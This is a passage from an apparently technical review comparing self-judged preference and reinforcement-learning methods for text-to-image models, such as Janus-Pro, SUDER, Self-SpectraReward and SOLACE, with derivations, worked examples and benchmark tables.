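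This suggests that more pairs and larger batches would help. Rao and Rachuri argue instead that more data would not remove the obstacle, but they tested only sets of 150, 153 and 288 pairs and acknowledge that they tried nothing larger. The rule in the question-answering pairs was easier to learn. About 42% of the improvement in answers came from making them longer, which training on many of those pairs would reward.

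The difference in gradient size matters when one run trains both tasks. Gradient clipping and the AdamW optimiser limit the size of the combined step, and the image pairs take up most of it, even though the two gradients are orthogonal and don't oppose each other. In the 7B model, joint training with equal weights lost the whole 0.26-point gain in question answering. Rao and Rachuri then gave question answering about 93% of the weight, close to the share that the token counts imply. Their balanced versions recovered at most 0.04 points, too little to distinguish from zero, so gradient size may not be the only cause of the interference.

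The near-zero cosine also fits poorly with Han and colleagues' theory that Janus-Pro's drawing and judging improve together because their gradients overlap. It doesn't refute the theory, which predicts overlap mainly between similar prompts, whereas Rao and Rachuri compared image pairs with questions about unrelated photographs.

### Discrete tokens do not block preference training

Rao and Rachuri argue that image quality stayed the same because it depends on all 576 tokens together, while DPO uses a sum of per-token log-probabilities that each carry little information about the whole image. Yet SEED-LLaMA and Emu3, which both generate images as discrete tokens, improved under SILMM, as did Janus-Pro.

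The closest counterexample is *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (Tong, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which applied DPO to Janus-Pro using 5,600 fixed pairs. The model generated four images for each training prompt from T2I-CompBench, and an external reward model picked the best and the worst. The average T2I-CompBench score rose from 38.6 to 53.9 with a reward model based on human preferences, and to 57.8 with the benchmark's own scorers. Tripling the number of prompts raised the 53.9 by only 0.4 points, so a few thousand pairs may be enough. As with SILMM, the gain was largely confined to prompts like those in training. The GenEval score went from 78.0 to between 77.3 and 80.0, depending on the reward model.

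Online reinforcement learning also adjusts token probabilities, so it should struggle if those probabilities were the obstacle. In *STAGE* (2025), such training raised the GenEval score of the 1-billion-parameter Janus-Pro from 0.64 to 0.80, with GenEval's scorer as the reward. The standard version of the algorithm lowered the score to 0.57, and an added reward for keeping the model's choices varied prevented that drop. The small model is evidently easy to damage, which fits Rao and Rachuri's results at that size, but it can also improve a great deal.

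A weaker version of their explanation may still hold. Two images generated from the same prompt can differ in many tokens, and most of those differences are unrelated to the mistake that makes one image worse. A few hundred pairs may be too few for the model to learn which differences matter.

### Three DPO recipes for the same model

Oh and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro with DPO in one of their OSPO experiments. The table compares that run with the two that failed.

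| | Han and colleagues | Rao and Rachuri, image pairs only | Oh and colleagues, DPO run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| $\beta$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Pairs | 1,326 or 2,265 | up to 288 | about 20,000 |
| Length of training | 30 passes | 1,000 steps, one pair each | 500 steps, 128 pairs each |
| Weights updated | whole language model | LoRA, rank 64, and generation head | LoRA, rank 64 |
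| Weight of SFT term | 0.1 | none | 2 by default |
| Source of the preference | self-judge | real photographs, or CLIP | altered prompts, filtered by the self-judge |
| Result | 35.21 → 35.44 on T2I-CompBench++ | 26.87 → 26.74 on CLIPScore | 0.418 → 0.700 on attributes |

(Han and colleagues' paper gives both numbers of pairs.)

The values of $\beta$ are unlikely to be the cause. A larger $\beta$ should hold the model closer to its reference, yet the model changed most in the run with the largest $\beta$. Rao and Rachuri also varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.5 in joint training and found no effect on image quality.

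The amount of training could explain Rao and Rachuri's result but probably not Han and colleagues'. Rao and Rachuri's model processed 1,000 image pairs, counting repeats, and Oh and colleagues' processed 64,000. Han and colleagues' model processed at least 40,000, although these came from 30 passes over the same few pairs.

The learning rate fits the results better. Oh and colleagues used ten times Rao and Rachuri's rate on LoRA weights of the same rank and scaling. Han and colleagues' rate is harder to compare because they updated the whole language model, which usually calls for smaller steps. SFT at that same rate raised their T2I-CompBench++ score by eight points, so the rate was high enough for SFT. It may still have been too low for DPO, because the gradients from two similar images partly cancel in DPO, while SFT trains only towards the chosen image. For Show-o, Han and colleagues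 used a rate 100 times higher, and DPO on only 226 pairs gained 1.8 points.

The pairs also differ in content. In OSPO the rejected image comes from an altered prompt, so the two images usually differ in something the prompt specifies. That probably makes learning easier, but it can't be essential, since Tong and colleagues used ordinary best-of-N pairing.

### How DPO can make both images less likely

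The gradients show when the DPO loss can fall while both images become less likely. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two images' log-probabilities. At the start of training, a plain DPO step moves the weights in the direction $g_w - g_l$. For a small step, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

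Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 1$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 2$ and $g_w \cdot g_l = 1.2$. The chosen image then changes by −0.2 and the rejected one by −0.8. The gap grows by 0.6 and the loss falls, although the model has become less likely to generate the chosen image. This happens when the two gradients are similar and the rejected image's is larger, so that making the rejected image less likely also makes the chosen one less likely.

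Researchers have observed the effect in language models. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it likelihood displacement and reports experiments in which training on a single prompt caused it. When the chosen and rejected answers had similar meanings, the words that gained most probability often meant the opposite of the chosen answer. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the probability of both chosen and rejected answers fell sharply, in training and on test data. Two candidate images for one prompt are often similar, so image pairs may be prone to the same problem. Likelihood displacement doesn't explain Rao and Rachuri's 7B result, though, because that model barely changed.

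Adding an SFT term counteracts the drop. With half of $g_w$ added to the step in the example, the chosen image changes by +0.3 and the rejected one by −0.2. The gap grows slightly less than it does without the term, but the chosen image becomes more likely than it was before the step.

Oh and colleagues give a second reason for the term. They argue that shape and layout depend on the whole token sequence, so the model benefits from a complete example to copy. Their tests on the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro show what the term contributes in practice:

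| Loss | Attributes | Layout | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.8 | 29.2 | 79.6 |
| SimPO | 77.9 | 41.6 | 78.5 |
| SimPO and SFT | 75.5 | 43.7 | 82.7 |
| Object-weighted SimPO | 77.6 | 42.8 | 79.4 |
| Object-weighted SimPO and SFT | 75.6 | 44.7 | 83.1 |
| Object-weighted DPO, other settings at their defaults | 70.0 | 44.8 | 80.8 |

SimPO alone produced the largest gain on attributes but slightly lowered the GenEval score. Adding the SFT term lowered the attribute score by about two points and raised the GenEval score by about four. Likelihood displacement would fit this pattern, but Oh and colleagues don't report the probabilities that would confirm it. Giving more weight to objects made little difference by comparison.

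The default settings include the SFT term, so the DPO run presumably had it too. Its effect was probably small, because it averages over the 576 tokens while standard DPO sums over them. With the listed weights, the SFT term's initial push towards the chosen image would have been about a seventieth of DPO's. DPO therefore probably accounts for most of the rise in the attribute score to 70.0.

### SFT, DPO and SimPO on self-selected images

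No loss was consistently best. SFT barely improved DreamLLM but beat DPO on Han and colleagues' two models. In OSPO, SimPO scored 75.6 on attributes and DPO scored 70.0. Oh and colleagues attribute this to SimPO having no reference model, which leaves it freer to change the generator. But they also used a different $\beta$ for each loss and trained for 800 steps with SimPO and 500 with DPO, so the gap may partly reflect those settings.

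Oh and colleagues don't report a run with supervised fine-tuning alone, so it is unclear how much of OSPO's gain comes from copying the images that Janus-Pro generates from expanded prompts.

None of these groups trained Janus-Pro-7B with SFT, DPO, SimPO, and DPO plus SFT on the same fixed set of self-selected pairs, choosing the learning rate separately for each loss. A fair test would do this, record the log-probabilities of both images during training, and include a run with shuffled labels. Oh and colleagues' training took 1.8 hours per round on eight A100 processors, so the main comparison, with four losses at three learning rates and three seeds each, would take only about 66 hours on the same machine.

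## SUDER and Self-SpectraReward: scoring an image by how well the prompt can be recovered

The self-judges described so far answer questions about a picture. A unified model can instead score a picture by computing how probable the original prompt is as a description of it. If the prompt is "a purple cat" and the cat in the picture is grey, the prompt is an unlikely description, and the score drops.

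### From word probabilities to a score

For a prompt $x$ of $T$ tokens and an image $y$, the score is the average log-probability of the prompt's tokens:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t},\, y).$$

A single pass through the network gives the probability of every word in the prompt, as it does for the tokens of a finished picture, so the model doesn't have to write anything. The table shows these probabilities for the prompt "a blue house and a purple cat" and two pictures, using invented numbers and one token per word. Image A matches the prompt, and image B shows a blue house and a grey cat.

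| Word | Image A: probability | Log | Image B: probability | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| blue | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| house | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| and | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| a | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| purple | 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| cat | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| **Score (mean)** | | **−0.77** | | **−1.20** |

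The grey cat makes "purple" twenty times less likely, and this one word lowers the average by 0.43.

"Blue" gets a probability of only 0.20 although both houses are blue, because a description could just as well start with "a small house". Some prompts therefore score lower than others whatever the picture shows. This doesn't matter if training compares only pictures generated from the same prompt. Subtracting the prompt's log-probability without any picture would correct for the difference between prompts, but it wouldn't change these comparisons, because it is the same for every candidate and cancels out, as $Z(x)$ does in DPO.

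*Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a mistake in a picture lowers the probability of the right word in real models. They scored correct and incorrect pictures against the same prompt, using four pairs for each kind of mistake. When the prompt asked for two cats and the picture showed five, the drop in probability was mainly on the word "Two". When a chair replaced a guitar, the probability of "guitar" fell sharply.

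Han and colleagues' shared-gradient calculation also uses the probability of a prompt given an image. Their explanation of why drawing and judging change together therefore fits a judge that scores images by this probability better than one that answers "1" or "0".

### SUDER: images and captions score each other

*SUDER* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Janus-Pro-7B with this score in both directions. For a prompt, the model samples eight images and scores each by the probability of the prompt given the image. For an image, it samples eight descriptions and scores each by the probability of the image given the description. In both cases, the model trains with SimPO on a preference pair made of the highest- and lowest-scoring outputs. This is best-of-N pairing with a different scoring method, except that SUDER samples new outputs from the current model as training proceeds.

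No outside model scores anything, but the 5,600 prompts come from T2I-CompBench and the pictures come from JourneyDB and COCO, without their captions. The largest gains are again on T2I-CompBench. The table compares training on images, on descriptions and on both, with all scores out of 100. HallusionBench and LLaVABench test image understanding.

| Test | Start | Images only | Descriptions only | Both |
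|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 64.3 | 78.2 | 53.1 | 77.7 |
| Shape | 34.9 | 57.9 | 33.6 | 57.6 |
| Texture | 48.5 | 72.7 | 41.4 | 72.9 |
| HallusionBench | 37.0 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| LLaVABench | 74.0 | 77.3 | 81.4 | 81.5 |

(The paper's main results table takes its colour and shape scores from the images-only run and its texture score from the run with both.)

Training Janus-Pro on descriptions alone lowered the colour score of its images by 11 points, which Hong and colleagues describe as a slight degradation. Its images did not get worse when it also trained on generating them. Training on images alone did not similarly harm understanding and raised the LLaVABench score, so better image generation can come with better understanding in this model.

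Gains outside the training benchmark were larger than for most of the methods described earlier. The GenEval score rose from 0.79 to 0.84, and counting rose from 0.57 to 0.70, though it had fallen under SILMM and the first version of OSPO. A possible reason is that Janus-Pro rarely outputs "no" for a picture with the wrong number of objects but still gives the word "three" a lower probability when the picture shows four. Hong and colleagues don't test this explanation, and OSPO's counting result also depended on the training settings. Oh and colleagues left SUDER out of some of their comparisons because Hong and colleagues had not released the trained model.

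In another experiment, Hong and colleagues trained two copies of Janus-Pro, one to generate images and one to describe them. They updated one copy at a time while the other stayed frozen and supplied the scores. Each copy became better at its own task than the single model that did both. The judge here comes from the same starting model but is no longer the model being trained, so the improvement may come from specialisation, from keeping the judge fixed for a while, or from both.

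### Scoring every image instead of choosing two

Two methods from 2026 use nearly the same score without preference pairs. *Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to X-Omni, which predicts discrete image tokens and turns them into pixels with a diffusion model. Self-SpectraReward, by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, applies it to BAGEL, a unified model from ByteDance that generates images by diffusion. Both methods train by online reinforcement learning, so they use every image in a group rather than only the best and worst.

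How strongly each image affects the update depends on its advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four images score −1.0, −1.2, −1.3 and −1.9. Their mean is −1.35 and their standard deviation is 0.34, so their advantages are about +1.0, +0.4, +0.1 and −1.6. Best-of-N pairing would keep only the first and last images, and DPO would not use the size of the gap between their scores.

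Graded scores can also mislead training when they are nearly equal. If the four images scored −1.300, −1.301, −1.302 and −1.303, dividing by their standard deviation would still produce advantages between +1.3 and −1.3. Differences that small are probably noise, but the model would train on them about as hard as on real ones. OSPO's preference-ambiguous pairs have the same problem, and a threshold can remove these groups just as it removes those pairs.

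Fresh samples matter because a fixed set of pairs goes out of date as the model stops making some of the mistakes in its old rejected images and may start making others. SILMM, HermesFlow and OSPO generate new images only between rounds, and they gained little after the first round. Online training generates new images at every step, and X-Omni's scores kept rising through 12,000 steps. SUDER, which also uses fresh samples, improved image generation steadily throughout training.

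Online training doesn't necessarily use more images than training on a fixed set. Self-SpectraReward generates 16 images for each of 32 prompts in each of 380 steps, about 195,000 in all, while SILMM needed 160,000 for one round on SEED-LLaMA. Online training takes a lot of compute because every run has to generate its own images, whereas a developer with a fixed set of pairs can reuse it to compare several losses and learning rates. Huang, Zhang and colleagues used 32 A100 processors, four times as many as OSPO needed. A fixed set also lets a developer inspect the images with another model before training, as Han and colleagues recommend.

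Self-SpectraReward uses the model as its own judge, so it doesn't need a separate reward model. This partly addresses Oh and colleagues' objection that online methods keep several models running during training. Scoring takes one pass per image and needs no list of questions.

Online training still has one drawback, which is that it pushes on the score continually and so gives the model more chances to exploit the judge's mistakes. Even an accurate score can be too narrow. Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using GenEval's own score as the reward. It reached 92.8 on GenEval, compared with 85.7 when it trained on prompt recovery with an external judge. On TIIF-Bench, which tests how well models follow instructions, the model trained on GenEval's score did worse, with 78.8 against 84.4 on short prompts and 75.3 against 84.6 on long ones.

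Hong and colleagues compared training on pairs with reinforcement learning, using SUDER's score on T2I-CompBench. SimPO on the best and worst images did slightly better than GRPO, the standard algorithm for group-based training. They suggest that the score is noisy and that keeping only the best and worst images filters out some of the noise. The choice of online algorithm also matters. With the same Self-SpectraReward score, BAGEL reached 85.3 on GenEval when trained with FlowGRPO and 89.5 when trained with AWM.

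### Results on X-Omni

Pan and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the prompt's tokens and take the $T$-th root. The result is the exponential of the average log-probability, so the ranking of images is the same but the gaps between scores differ. Images A and B in the example would score 0.46 and 0.30. Pan and colleagues call the reward token-level because it is computed from the probability of every token, but each image gets a single score.

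Training used 50,000 text prompts about positions, quantities and fine details, and no outside images.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| GenEval, two objects with a colour each | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| GenEval++ | 0.282 | 0.404 |
| DPG-Bench | 84.08 | 85.68 |

GenEval++ uses prompts with three or more objects, and GPT-4.1 grades the images. Scores improved most on prompts that combine positions with counts, from 0.150 to 0.525, but fell from 0.500 to 0.400 on plain counting. The test is small, so that drop may be due to chance.

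Pan and colleagues also trained a version of X-Omni that understands images slightly better than the regular one but is worse at generating them, with a starting score of only 0.21 on GenEval. Its score rose by 138%, to about 0.50, compared with 19% for the regular version. They take this as evidence that the method works best when a model judges images much better than it generates them. The result is consistent with that explanation, but a model that starts at 0.21 also has more easy improvements available, and its final score was still below the regular version's starting score.

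To show that the score reflects details, they removed words for counts, colours and positions from the prompts and found that the score fell. This is weak evidence, because removing an easily predicted word lowers the average probability even if the picture has no influence on it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem with the cats and the guitar by changing the picture and keeping the prompt the same.

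The training had little overall effect on image understanding. X-Omni's score on MMT-Bench, a broad test of this ability, rose from 49.76 to 49.92. Pan and colleagues emphasise five MMT-Bench subtasks, where scores rose by 1.4 to 5.1 points, but scores fell on five of six other understanding benchmarks, by less than a point on four and by 3 points out of 712 on the fifth.

### BAGEL as its own judge and against larger ones

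Huang, Zhang and colleagues trained BAGEL with its own scores and with scores from eight external judges. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge | GenEval | TIIF-Bench, short | TIIF-Bench, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.0 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 83.6 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 84.9 | 78.5 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.8 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 88.3 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
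| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 | 84.3 | 83.4 |
| BAGEL itself | 89.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 |
| BAGEL itself, without the generator's features | 87.8 | 83.6 | 84.7 |

BAGEL did about as well when trained on its own scores as on those of the best external judge, Qwen3-VL-30B, and better than on those of a judge with 235 billion parameters. Compared with training on Qwen3-VL-30B's scores, training on its own put it 1.2 points ahead on GenEval, or about seven of the 553 prompts, and slightly behind on TIIF-Bench. On GenEval 2 it reached 33.9 with its own scores, 31.8 with Qwen3-VL-30B's and 23.6 without training. Han and colleagues also found that a larger judge added little, although their larger judge did do better.

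Huang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the match between judge and generator, which they say share a vision encoder and the same pretraining data. But their appendix describes two encoders in BAGEL, one for understanding images and one for generating them, and the self-judge receives features from both by default. Without the generation encoder's features, its GenEval score equals the score with Qwen3-VL-8B as judge (last row of the table). So the self-judge's lead on GenEval depends on an input that no external judge had.

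The results also show that a model's general ability is a poor guide to its value as a judge here. The score depends on how well the model predicts captions, which further training in reasoning and following instructions may not improve. For example, Gemma3-12B without instruction training was a better judge than the instruction-trained version on GenEval (88.7 against 87.5) and on short TIIF-Bench prompts, and the two tied on long ones.

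OmniGen2, another unified model, improved its average over four tests from 79.7 to 83.7 with Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge, and to 84.9 with its own understanding branch, which has only 3 billion parameters. Self-judging has therefore improved a model other than BAGEL, though variation between training runs isn't reported for either experiment.

How the judge scored the images made a much larger difference. When it rated each image from 1 to 5, BAGEL's GenEval score fell to 77.7. Using the probability of "yes" to a single question about the prompt gave 83.1, still below the untrained model, while prompt recovery gave 89.5. In SILMM, a single question had worked almost as well as several. BAGEL may give most of its images nearly the same high probability of "yes", so that dividing by the standard deviation turns the small differences between them into noise.

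Splitting the prompt into questions did much better. An earlier method, AlphaGRPO, trained BAGEL with a reward based on such questions and scored 85.0 on GenEval. When Huang, Zhang and colleagues used the same reward with the AWM algorithm, the score was 88.0. Two thirds of Self-SpectraReward's lead over the published AlphaGRPO result therefore comes from the training algorithm, and the remaining 1.5 points come from scoring by prompt recovery.

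### UniRL and Ask, Solve, Generate

Two related methods recover parts of the prompt by asking open questions. In *UniRL*, Mao, Yang and Shou (2025) give the model a prompt such as "a photo of three vases" and then ask it how many items are in the picture it drew. The prompt already contains the right answer, so the reward depends only on whether the model's reply includes the words "three" and "vase". The prompts follow GenEval's six categories, and half of the 160 object names come from GPT-4o.

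With GRPO, Show-o's GenEval score rose from 0.60 to 0.71, and that of Janus, the predecessor of Janus-Pro, rose from 0.60 to 0.65. Mao and colleagues also trained Show-o with a different form of SFT from the one in earlier sections. Here the model learns to give the correct answer about its own picture, and the gradient passes back through the answer into the image tokens. This raised Show-o's GenEval score to 0.77, but its accuracy in naming a single object in other models' pictures fell from 0.99 to 0.08. SFT failed altogether on Janus, which uses different formats for generating and reading images. HermesFlow scored 0.61 in the same tests, only 0.01 above the original Show-o, which supports Han and colleagues' finding that HermesFlow improved little.

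*Ask, Solve, Generate* (Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) starts from 10,000 unlabelled images instead of prompts. The model describes an image, draws a new one from the description, and answers the same questions about both. It earns a reward for matching answers and for a caption of the new image that resembles the first description. For some models, the reward also uses a frozen similarity model like CLIP, so those runs aren't fully self-judged.

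BAGEL's GenEval score rose from 82% to 85%, and two other unified models gained three points each. On one of them, BLIP3o-8B, the full method raised the score from 84% to 87%. Training only the generator gave 86%, so improving the judge at the same time added one point. The score was 84% without the questions and 85% without the captions. Updating all the weights instead of a small set of added weights lowered it to 83%, below the untrained model. BAGEL's 85% isn't comparable with Self-SpectraReward's 89.5, partly because Huang, Zhang and colleagues use a language model to rewrite the GenEval prompts before BAGEL generates the images.

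### What prompt recovery misses

The score covers only what the prompt mentions. If a third picture showed the blue house, the purple cat and also a dog, every word of the prompt could be as probable as for image A, and the two pictures would tie. The dog would most likely lower the probability of the end-of-text marker after "cat", because the model would give more probability to "and a dog" coming next. Huang, Zhang and colleagues leave this marker out of the score. Including it lowered GenEval from 89.5 to 88.5, probably because it has an outsized effect on short prompts, but leaving it out makes extra objects harder to detect. Extra copies of an object are easier to detect when the prompt gives a number, as with the five cats.

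An image can also score well despite blur, distorted hands or dull composition, as long as the model still recognises the objects. Huang, Zhang and colleagues say that the score doesn't directly measure beauty or safety, and suggest combining it with other rewards. They also note that it can miss details that are implied but not stated in the prompt, such as steam above hot coffee.

Long prompts create a different difficulty, because a single mistake has less effect on the average. In the seven-word example, the wrong colour lowered the average by 0.43, but in a prompt of 80 tokens the same mistake would lower it by less than 0.04. Small changes in the probabilities of the other 79 tokens could easily hide it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tried standardising the scores token by token before averaging. The best version raised BAGEL's score on long TIIF-Bench prompts from 84.3 to 85.1 but lowered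 its GenEval score from 89.5 to 88.4, so they kept the plain average.

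## SOLACE and related methods: diffusion models that judge without answering questions

A model that judges its own images by answering questions about them or recovering the prompt must be able to interpret images as well as generate them, which many image generators can't do. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two widely used families of diffusion models, take a prompt and a noisy picture and return an estimate that separates the picture from the noise. They can't output "yes", "no" or a caption. They also need a different form of DPO, because nobody can compute the probability that such a model assigns to a finished picture.

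### From noise removal to Diffusion-DPO

During training, a diffusion model receives a picture with a known amount of random noise added and learns to predict that noise. To draw, it starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes a little of it and repeats. As Lai and colleagues describe, this refines coarse structure into fine detail. In the standard formulation each step also has a random part, so countless sequences of noisy pictures can end in the same image. The probability of image $y_0$ is the total over all of them,

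$$\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x) = \int \pi_\theta(y_0, y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x)\; dy_1 \cdots dy_T,$$

where $y_T$ is pure noise and the other $y_t$ are the stages in between. This integral is far too large to evaluate. Janus-Pro avoids the problem because it can produce a given sequence of 576 tokens in only one way.

Wallace and colleagues avoided the integral in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO. The derivation, which Jiang, Wen and Liu (2026) outline in *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance*, starts from the ordinary DPO loss but compares whole sequences of noisy pictures instead of finished images. The log-ratio of a sequence is the sum of the log-ratios of its $T$ steps, or $T$ times their average. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its value at an average is never higher than the average of its values. Moving the average over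 steps outside the function therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, which training can lower using one randomly chosen step at a time.

Each denoising step samples from a Gaussian distribution, so a squared distance can replace its log-probability, much as in SILMM's loss for DreamLLM. This distance reduces to the model's error in predicting the noise. As a final simplification, training adds fresh noise to the finished image, which avoids storing the noisy intermediate images from generation.

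Write $e_\theta(y)$ for the squared error of the model in training when it predicts the noise added to image $y$, and $e_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference model's error on the same noisy image. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Diffusion-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(C\,\big[\,\big(e_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - e_\theta(y_w)\big) - \big(e_{\text{ref}}(y_l) - e_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]\Big),$$

averaged over pairs, noise levels and samples of noise. The positive constant $C$ absorbs $\beta$, the number of steps and a weight for the noise level. The first difference is positive when the model predicts the noise on the chosen image better than its reference does. The second is negative when the model predicts the noise on the rejected image worse, which also lowers the loss.

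Here is one noise level with invented errors:

| Image | Reference model's error | Trained model's error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.2000 | 0.1998 | 0.0002 |
| Rejected | 0.2100 | 0.2101 | −0.0001 |

The bracket is 0.0003. *SUDO* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses $C = 2{,}500$, taken from the official code, which gives a margin of 0.75. The implied probability of the recorded preference is then $\sigma(0.75)$, or 0.68, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.39. Because $C$ is so large, changes in the fourth decimal place are enough to lower the loss this much.

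As with ordinary DPO, only the gap counts, so the loss can fall while the model gets worse at both images.

Jiang and colleagues show how Diffusion-DPO can fail even with perfect labels. They trained a small diffusion model on points from eight clusters in a plane, marked half of the clusters as good, and applied Diffusion-DPO to random pairs. The model drifted away from the correct distribution and, with long training, collapsed onto part of it. They therefore train with DPO only briefly and amplify its effect when generating images. At each step, they subtract the original model's prediction from the tuned model's and add a multiple of the difference to the original prediction. The idea comes from classifier-free guidance, the usual way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt, which exaggerates the difference between predictions made with and without the prompt.

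### Class-conditional self-reward: other models do the judging

Diffusion-DPO doesn't depend on where the preferences come from. Wallace and colleagues used human votes. To replace those votes, a model that can't describe the images it generates needs some other way to compare them.

In *Class-Conditional Self-Reward Mechanism for Improved Text-to-Image Models*, El Ghazouali, Gucciardi and Michelucci (2024) write that text-to-image models can't judge their own data, and they use other models as judges. The language model Mistral-7B wrote 200 prompts about elephants and giraffes, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated ten images for each. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, then answered ten questions about each image's realism and content. From the best-scoring images, the object detector YOLO-World picked the one in which it detected the animal with the highest confidence.

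The generator therefore selects nothing, despite the method's name, and it is trained with SFT rather than DPO. The detector is needed because LLaVA's scores tie easily. In the published example, four of the ten images share the top score of 8.

The results are modest. The abstract reports performance at least 60% better than that of existing models, but the experiments compare CLIP scores on 50 prompts about the same kind of subject. The trained model won close to half of the comparisons outright and won or tied about 70%.

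### SOLACE: confidence as a reward

*Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Intrinsic Self-Confidence Rewards* (Kim and Cho, 2026) introduces SOLACE, a method that uses the generator to judge its own images. SOLACE adds noise to an image the model has just generated and measures how accurately the model recovers that noise. It treats a small error as a sign that the model is confident in the image.

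The main experiments use Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which has 2.5 billion parameters and works on a compressed version of the image. For each prompt the model draws 16 images. SOLACE then takes eight samples of noise, four random ones and their negatives, and uses the same eight for every image so that no candidate gets an easier test. At noise level $t$, between 0 and 1, it mixes image and noise as $y_t = (1-t)\,y_0 + t\,\epsilon$ and asks the model for $\epsilon$. The reward is

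$$R(x, y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} -\log\big(\text{MSE}_t + \delta\big),$$

where $\text{MSE}_t$ is the mean squared error over the eight samples, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of noise levels and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. An error of 0.50 gives a score of 0.69 and an error of 0.40 gives 0.92.

SOLACE trains by online reinforcement learning, as Self-SpectraReward does, so it uses all 16 images and forms no preference pairs. The model uses classifier-free guidance to generate images but not to score them. Training for 2,000 iterations takes about 30 hours on eight GPUs, according to Kim and Cho's supplement.

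| Test | Medium, before | Medium, with SOLACE | Large (8.1 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Text rendering | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| CLIPScore | 0.282 | 0.288 | 0.289 |
| PickScore | 22.34 | 22.41 | 22.91 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

The text-rendering test compares the words in a picture with those the prompt asked for. PickScore and ImageReward come from models trained to predict which images people vote for. On GenEval and text rendering, the medium model scored almost as high as a model more than three times its size. In about 3,600 answers, forty people also preferred the medium model's pictures to the original model's for both appearance and prompt match.

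The training prompts came from the text-rendering task, which probably explains part of that gain. Training on GenEval-style prompts instead raised the text-rendering score to only 0.62, while the GenEval score was 0.71 with either set of prompts. The GenEval gain therefore doesn't depend on training prompts that resemble the test, unlike most of the gains that SILMM and OSPO made on T2I-CompBench++.

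Below-average images contributed to the result, as rejected images did for DreamLLM. When Kim and Cho removed the penalty for low-confidence images, GenEval fell to 0.69 and text rendering to 0.62. When they used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, GenEval was also 0.69 and text rendering stayed at its starting value of 0.61. A judge that changes along with the generator did better in this experiment, though the gap on GenEval is small and the runs were not repeated.

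### What confidence measures

Kim and Cho note that their score approximates a log-likelihood, so a high score means roughly that the model assigns the image a high probability given the prompt. Prompt recovery instead measures how probable the prompt is given the image. By Bayes' rule, the two differ by the image's overall probability, which SOLACE does not remove from its score. An image that is easy to denoise whatever the prompt, such as a bare wall, can therefore score well.

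Training fails if it covers more than the last 60% of the sampling steps, or if the model generates its candidates without guidance. The model's confidence rises sharply while its images turn blank or textureless, because noise is easy to recover from an empty picture. The penalty for departing from the reference model wasn't enough to prevent this. Using 32 images per prompt instead of 16 also hurt results, lowering GenEval to 0.61, below the untrained model, and ImageReward to 0.16. Kim and Cho attribute this to having fewer different prompts in each batch.

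With the recommended settings, they found no sign of such damage. The variety of images for a single prompt stayed the same, and so did CLIPScore on prompts with rare combinations of objects.

SOLACE's evidence that confidence tracks quality is indirect. Average confidence was 0.31 for images drawn in 10 steps without guidance, 0.52 for 10 steps with guidance, and 0.98 for 20 steps with guidance. This shows that the score can separate carelessly drawn images from carefully drawn ones. For training, it must also identify which of 16 equally carefully drawn images has the right number of chairs. None of the ablations tests this or replaces the score with random numbers, as Qu and colleagues did for SILMM.

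A judge that can interpret images probably provides more information. Huang, Zhang and colleagues used prompt recovery and an external judge with the same generator and scored almost 15 points higher on GenEval, although the two groups' prompts and training differed.

Results on other models are weaker. In the supplement, FLUX.1-Dev improved at text rendering, from 0.61 to 0.65, but stayed at 0.66 on GenEval. The large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.58 on GenEval, but its ImageReward score fell from 0.70 to 0.65. Kim and Cho's starting GenEval value for this model is also far below the published 0.71. When the medium model generated images at 1024 × 1024 pixels, twice the width and height used in training, its GenEval score still rose by six points, but PickScore and ImageReward fell.

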